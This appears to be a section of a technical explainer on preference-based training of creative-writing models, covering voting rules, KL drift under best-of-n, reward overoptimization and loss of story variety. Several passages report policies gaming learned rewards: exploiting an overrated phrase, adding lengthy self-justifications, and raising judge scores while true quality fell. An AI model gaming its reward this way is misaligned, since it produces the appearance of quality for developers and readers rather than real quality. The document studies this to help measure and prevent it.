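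A policy trained on such preferences has no score to maximize, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains it to write answers that people would prefer to a competing policy's. For the three-story cycle, the solution is to write each story a third of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that, without a drift penalty, the policy keeps more than one answer only when no answer beats each of the others by a majority. With an ordinary reward, full optimization tends to settle on one answer whether or not such an answer exists.

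This protects minorities only when there is a cycle. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, A beats B, so the policy would always write A, even though average satisfaction favours B. When there is a cycle, the policy chooses among the answers at random, so each of the three readers would get their favourite story a third of the time, whereas a personal model could give it to them every time.

### Choosing a voting rule

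A developer who has to use one score for everyone can still choose how to combine people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, which applies equally to 23 readers ranking three stories.

| Number of readers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
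| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each of the three stories wins under a different voting rule. Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs rule resolves by dropping the narrowest one, A's win over B, leaving B first.

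A developer could apply a rule openly by having several readers rank the answers to each prompt, then using the rule to combine their rankings before training the reward model. Alternatively, a model could predict how different kinds of people would rate each answer, and the developer could use the rule to combine the predictions for a representative sample. Having several people rank everything is expensive, and predicted ratings have all the problems of personal models.

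Which rule to choose depends on what it will be used for. Policies often write near-copies, so a developer might want a rule under which copies of one story can't change whether a different story wins. Instant runoff and ranked pairs have this property, but Borda count doesn't. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few reasonable-sounding requirements all at once unless one person decides everything.

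Readers may also misreport their preferences if they know how their ratings will be combined. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, one person thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what that person wants. Using the median prevents this because it is 6 either way. But the median also doesn't reflect how strongly that person dislikes the answer, which the developer sometimes needs to know.

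The developer still has to decide whose votes count. If Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers each had one equal vote, as in most elections, lay readers would cast 95 per cent of the votes, and the pooled verdict on writing quality would favour the prompted AI prose. A developer could give trained readers more weight, or build separate systems for the two groups. Conitzer and colleagues discuss both options but warn that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily. Separate systems also leave open which group's preference a magazine should follow when it has room for only one story.

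## Training a writing model against a learned reward

A reward model is trained on existing stories, but a policy trained against it starts to write different ones, favouring whatever scores highly. The reward model may be much less accurate on these new stories than on the pairs the developer tested it with, so how far training moves the policy and when training stops both matter.

### How far each method moves the policy

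Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, but the selected stories aren't typical of the policy. To measure the drift, let *u* be the share of the policy's stories that score below a given one. In a single draw, all values of *u* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The best of *n* draws falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from a single draw is therefore

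$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Measured with natural logarithms, the drift is about 0.64 nats for *n* = 4, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 3.17 for *n* = 64, assuming no two stories have the same score. It grows slowly because selection can make a story at most *n* times as probable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to *n* = 60,000, where the drift was still only about 10 nats.

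Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. If training could fully maximize the reward minus the drift penalty, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and one scores 0.5 higher, so that 62 per cent of readers should prefer it. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the ideal policy also writes that story 62 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes that story about 148 times as often as the other. A small penalty therefore makes the ideal policy almost always write the story that a modest majority prefers. Real training runs move towards this ideal but stop before reaching it.

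The third method, online preference optimization, needs only verdicts, so it suits generative reward models. The current policy writes two new stories for a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Hosseini and colleagues applied the same loss to correct and incorrect solutions.

Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs, but in the online version the pairs change with the policy, so the judge must keep comparing stories unlike those it was trained on. With β = 0.02, the restraint on drift is weak, because training has to widen the gap between the two stories' log-probabilities by 50 before the winner's predicted chance of being preferred reaches 73 per cent.

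### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a learned reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with the large one.

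The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\gamma'\log d),$$

with constants that depend on the size and training data of the small model. They chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

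The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2γ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a reward model gave its best results at *n* = 16, the entire gain would disappear by about *n* = 4,200. Few developers would sample that many stories, so best-of-*n* is fairly safe in practice. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the model can keep drifting for as long as training continues. It also used far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar change in score, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method doesn't indicate what is safe for the other.

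Noise in the learned score explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Noise of this kind only makes the gains smaller. True quality falls only if the errors are worse among high-scoring answers. This can happen when the policy finds a kind of text that the reward model overrates, as did the chatbot that learned to write "Bye! Sending Love!"

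Better reward models delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times didn't. The drift penalty stopped the policy sooner, but the policy was no better at a given distance than one trained without a penalty, so the effect was like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

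Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting the objective for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the safe amount of drift depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can improve average quality by more than

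$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *K* is the drift in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, the first term gives a limit of 1.92 standard deviations. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 above the mean, so selection with a perfect reward comes close to the limit.

The second term limits the gain that the data can support. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further drift brings no guaranteed gain and risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, more data raises the attainable gain only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by about 11 per cent if *p* is close to 1. For best-of-*n*, where drift grows with log *n*, the rule implies that *n* can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

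Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The prompts were general chatbot requests, including code and mathematics, and again no people judged the answers. The rule probably predicts how the drift limit should change as data increases better than it predicts the limit's exact value for fiction.

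### When the more accurate judge trains the weaker policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran a similar experiment on stories. They finetuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 LitBench pairs to predict which story had more Reddit votes. The model gave only a verdict, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used this model as the reference to relabel about 22,000 other pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its labels.

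Each size of judge had two versions, one trained by ordinary finetuning to give a verdict immediately and the other trained by reinforcement learning to reason first. On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the reference 83.2 per cent of the time, up from 60.0 per cent before training.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the software discarded the pair. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories, and the reference model compared samples from different stages and different runs. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are Bradley-Terry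 scores in larger units. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64 per cent win rate.

The table gives the peak rating of the policy trained by the verdict-only judge minus that of the policy trained by the reasoning judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Verdict-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
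| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, although it was the less accurate judge on fixed pairs. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight settings and was clearly above zero in five. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons. Each line comes from a single training run, and a second run could give a different result.

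Accuracy was also a poor guide to which version of the same judge would produce the better policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

In one run, the policy overoptimized its reward between steps 320 and 460. Its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. A fall of that size on the reference scale means the earlier stories would beat the later ones about 85 per cent of the time. After their peaks, policies trained with reasoning judges declined by 130 points on average, and those trained with verdict-only judges declined by 60.

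Training against a larger judge usually produced a better policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A weaker drift penalty also helped. In runs of 260 steps, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak reference rating from under 400 to over 1,100. This is consistent with the earlier work on overoptimization, since a strongly penalized policy may not have drifted far enough to reach its peak.

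Raychev and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a more accurate judge could train a worse policy, but they didn't measure either. First, accuracy on fixed pairs counts every error equally, whereas an error during training matters more if it pushes the policy in a consistent direction. Second, the fixed pairs contain only human stories, so a reasoning judge may have learned arguments that work for those stories but fail on the policy's output. The two kinds of judge also differ in how they learned, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

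Alternatively, the verdict-only judges may have benefited from resembling the reference. All the models come from the Qwen3 family, and the reference is also a verdict-only judge. On unfamiliar stories, it may share biases with the other verdict-only judges that are unrelated to what readers like. To check, Raychev and colleagues had another model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the peak outputs from two of the settings. It chose the story from the policy trained by the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no evidence of a difference.

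The results are less favourable when split by setting. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the verdict-only side won 17 of 40, where the reference ratings imply about 69 per cent. With 14-billion-parameter judges, it won 25 of 40, where they imply about 82 per cent. The second model's choices therefore seem to show a much smaller advantage than the reference ratings do, if they show one at all. They can't settle which kind of judge leads to stories that people prefer, because the second model is also a verdict-only Qwen3 model.

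No people judged the trained policies' stories. The reference ratings are a doubtful measure of what readers would think, because crowdworkers agreed with Fein and colleagues' vote-trained model on only 56.4 per cent of comparisons between machine-written stories. It is safer to conclude that the judges' ranking on fixed pairs didn't hold in training, even when the same reference supplied their labels and graded the stories.

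### Loss of variety

In one of the highest-rated verdict-only runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94 per cent of the stories had the same opening line, although the prompts were different. The judge compared only two stories for one prompt at a time, so a good opening line received the same credit however often the policy reused it.

Any method that raises the probability of high-scoring stories will reduce variety to some extent, as the formula for the ideal policy implies. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) traces this loss in fiction through the stages of one model's training, from the base model through finetuning and DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also cites earlier findings that training on human feedback reduces variety more than finetuning does, and that base models do better than their finetuned versions on tasks that need unpredictable output,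 such as creative writing.

The loss of variety is easy to miss if a user reads one story at a time. It becomes a problem when a writer asks for several ideas, or when thousands of people use the same model. It also weakens best-of-*n*, because 16 nearly identical samples leave little to choose from.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the DPO loss to favour unusual winners. For each story in the training data, they computed its deviation, the average distance from the other stories for the same prompt:

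$$\delta_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j).$$

They then multiplied the loss for each pair by the winner's deviation. Suppose two stories for a prompt about a new king both describe a nervous ruler and are 0.2 apart, while a third, about a bear prince, is 0.8 from each. The deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so a pair won by the bear story counts 1.6 times as much as a pair won by either of the others. The method doesn't reward strangeness alone, because a strange story benefits only if it wins. It needs at least three stories per prompt, because two stories always have the same deviation.

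The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, with votes used to indicate quality. The best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was about as varied as the human stories in the dataset, and its measured quality was similar to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23 per cent more variety for a 5 per cent drop in a quality score based on Reddit votes. Human comparisons of the new model with ordinary DPO and GPT-4o supported the automatic results. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but Chung and colleagues could fix this by adjusting the loss or using only high-quality examples.

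Other remedies change the reward or the starting model. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains for both quality and variety, using a determinant to measure how much a set of answers varies. For two answers with similarity *s*, such a determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.75 when *s* is 0.5 but only 0.19 when *s* is 0.9, so near-copies get little reward for variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains the base model further on a varied collection of creative writing, so that reinforcement learning has more to select from.

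*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a finetuned model to insert special markers into its own text, after which it writes more like a base model. Annotators rated its stories more creative than the ordinary finetuned model's in 70.3 per cent of cases. This is encouraging, but the annotators judged single stories, and a model can write creative stories that all resemble each other.

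The choice of diversity measure matters because two stories can share few words and still both begin with a character waking up and end with a quiet reconciliation. Most studies count different words or compare numerical representations of the texts. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* instead examines each story's emotional arc and type of opening. Both became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve variety.

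### Policies trained with pairwise judges

*Writing-Zero* and *UniCreative* used pairwise judges to train writing models, mainly to avoid the overoptimization they expected from scalar rewards.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model on about 200,000 preference pairs, mostly in Chinese, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They also trained a pairwise judge on about 10,000 of the clearest writing pairs. The judge generates principles for the request, criticizes both answers and scores each from 0 to 10. On new pairs of cultural and creative writing, the scalar model picked the preferred answer 64.7 per cent of the time and the judge 57.5 per cent.

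They trained a policy with each, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. With the pairwise judge, they used the scheme from *Rewarding Creativity*, in which each answer has to beat a reference answer picked at random from its group. They dropped a prompt if the reference was so good or bad that at least 13 of the 16 answers got the same reward.

| Measure | Scalar reward | Pairwise judge |
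|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative-writing pairs (%) | 64.7 | 57.5 |
| Trained policy, in-house test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained policy, WritingBench (out of 10) | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Mean length of answer | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of self-justification | 417 | 58 |

Training against the less accurate judge again produced the better policy, as scored by a separate in-house reward model that Jia and colleagues say agrees closely with human ratings. The policy trained on the scalar reward added long explanations of how well it had met the request, and some of its answers turned into gibberish early in training. That policy still scored higher on WritingBench, a public test graded by a language model.

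In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the judge that wrote a critique trained the better policy, whereas in Raychev and colleagues' the judges that gave only a verdict did. Both results show that a lead of several points on fixed pairs can vanish in training. Jia and colleagues' comparison has its own confounds, because the two rewards differed in training data and in the algorithm that used them, as well as in format.

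*Writing-Zero* reports human evaluations only for Writing-R1, a sister of the Writing-Zero policy that started from a finetuned model instead of a base model. On 166 requests, Writing-R1 beat its starting model 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times, which is a clear improvement. Against a policy trained from the same starting model with the scalar reward, it won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120. A difference of ten could easily be chance, so the human evaluations support training with the judge but don't yet show that it works better than a scalar reward.

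*UniCreative* trained its judge on LitBench and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.7 per cent on LitBench. For each prompt, the policy writes six answers, and the judge compares each with another from the same group. A win adds 2 points and a loss subtracts 2.

Two rules also affect the reward. Long pieces must begin with a plan and short ones must not, with a penalty of 5 for breaking this rule. Answers that are too short for a long task, or too long for a short one, lose up to 5 more. These penalties can outweigh the judge's decision, since a story that wins its comparison but lacks the required plan gets −3, while one that loses but follows both rules gets −2.

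The 8-billion-parameter policy's score on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and from 73.7 to 80.8 in the literature and art category. The share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0 to 93.6 per cent. Language models did all the grading, and the paper reports no human evaluation of the trained policies. The WritingBench gains are particularly hard to trust because a policy that had started writing gibberish got the higher score on that test. Some of the improvement may also come from following the rules on planning and length, which a developer could have enforced without a reward model.

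### Choosing a reward model

Agreement on fixed pairs is still worth measuring because it rules out judges that have learned very little. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy optimized against a trained 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge peaked at 961 points, while one optimized against the same judge without training reached 476. But a developer should treat judges whose agreement differs by only several points as equally good and keep more than one, including earlier checkpoints.

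The next test should use stories from the policy itself. A developer could draw 16 stories for each of 100 prompts and have readers compare the highest-scoring one with one drawn at random, without knowing which is which. If readers choose the highest-scoring story only slightly more than half the time, the reward captures little of what they care about, and reinforcement learning would mostly amplify its errors. If they choose it clearly more often, best-of-16 is already useful and may be enough. It requires generating 16 stories for each one returned, but its KL divergence from the policy can't exceed 1.84 nats, and the developer can turn it off.

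For reinforcement learning or online DPO, a developer learns more from a short training run with each remaining candidate reward model than from another benchmark. The developer can't compare the resulting policies by their rewards, because each was trained to score well on a different reward model, so readers have to compare the stories the policies write. A language model from another family that had no part in the training can do some of the comparisons more cheaply, provided the developer checks its judgments against readers' judgments of the same stories.

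The developer then needs to keep collecting human comparisons during the main run, since a reward model that works on early stories may fail on later ones. Two hundred comparisons between the current policy and an earlier checkpoint have a margin of error of about 7 points and take about 17 hours of reading for stories of 550 words. If the learned reward has gone up but readers no longer prefer the newer stories, the developer should return to the earlier checkpoint. The new comparisons can also help train the next reward model, because they cover the kind of story on which the current one fails, but some must be held out for testing.

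Pairwise comparisons won't reveal a loss of variety, whether a person or a model makes them. To catch it, someone also has to read a few dozen of the policy's stories from different prompts in a row, starting with the first lines.
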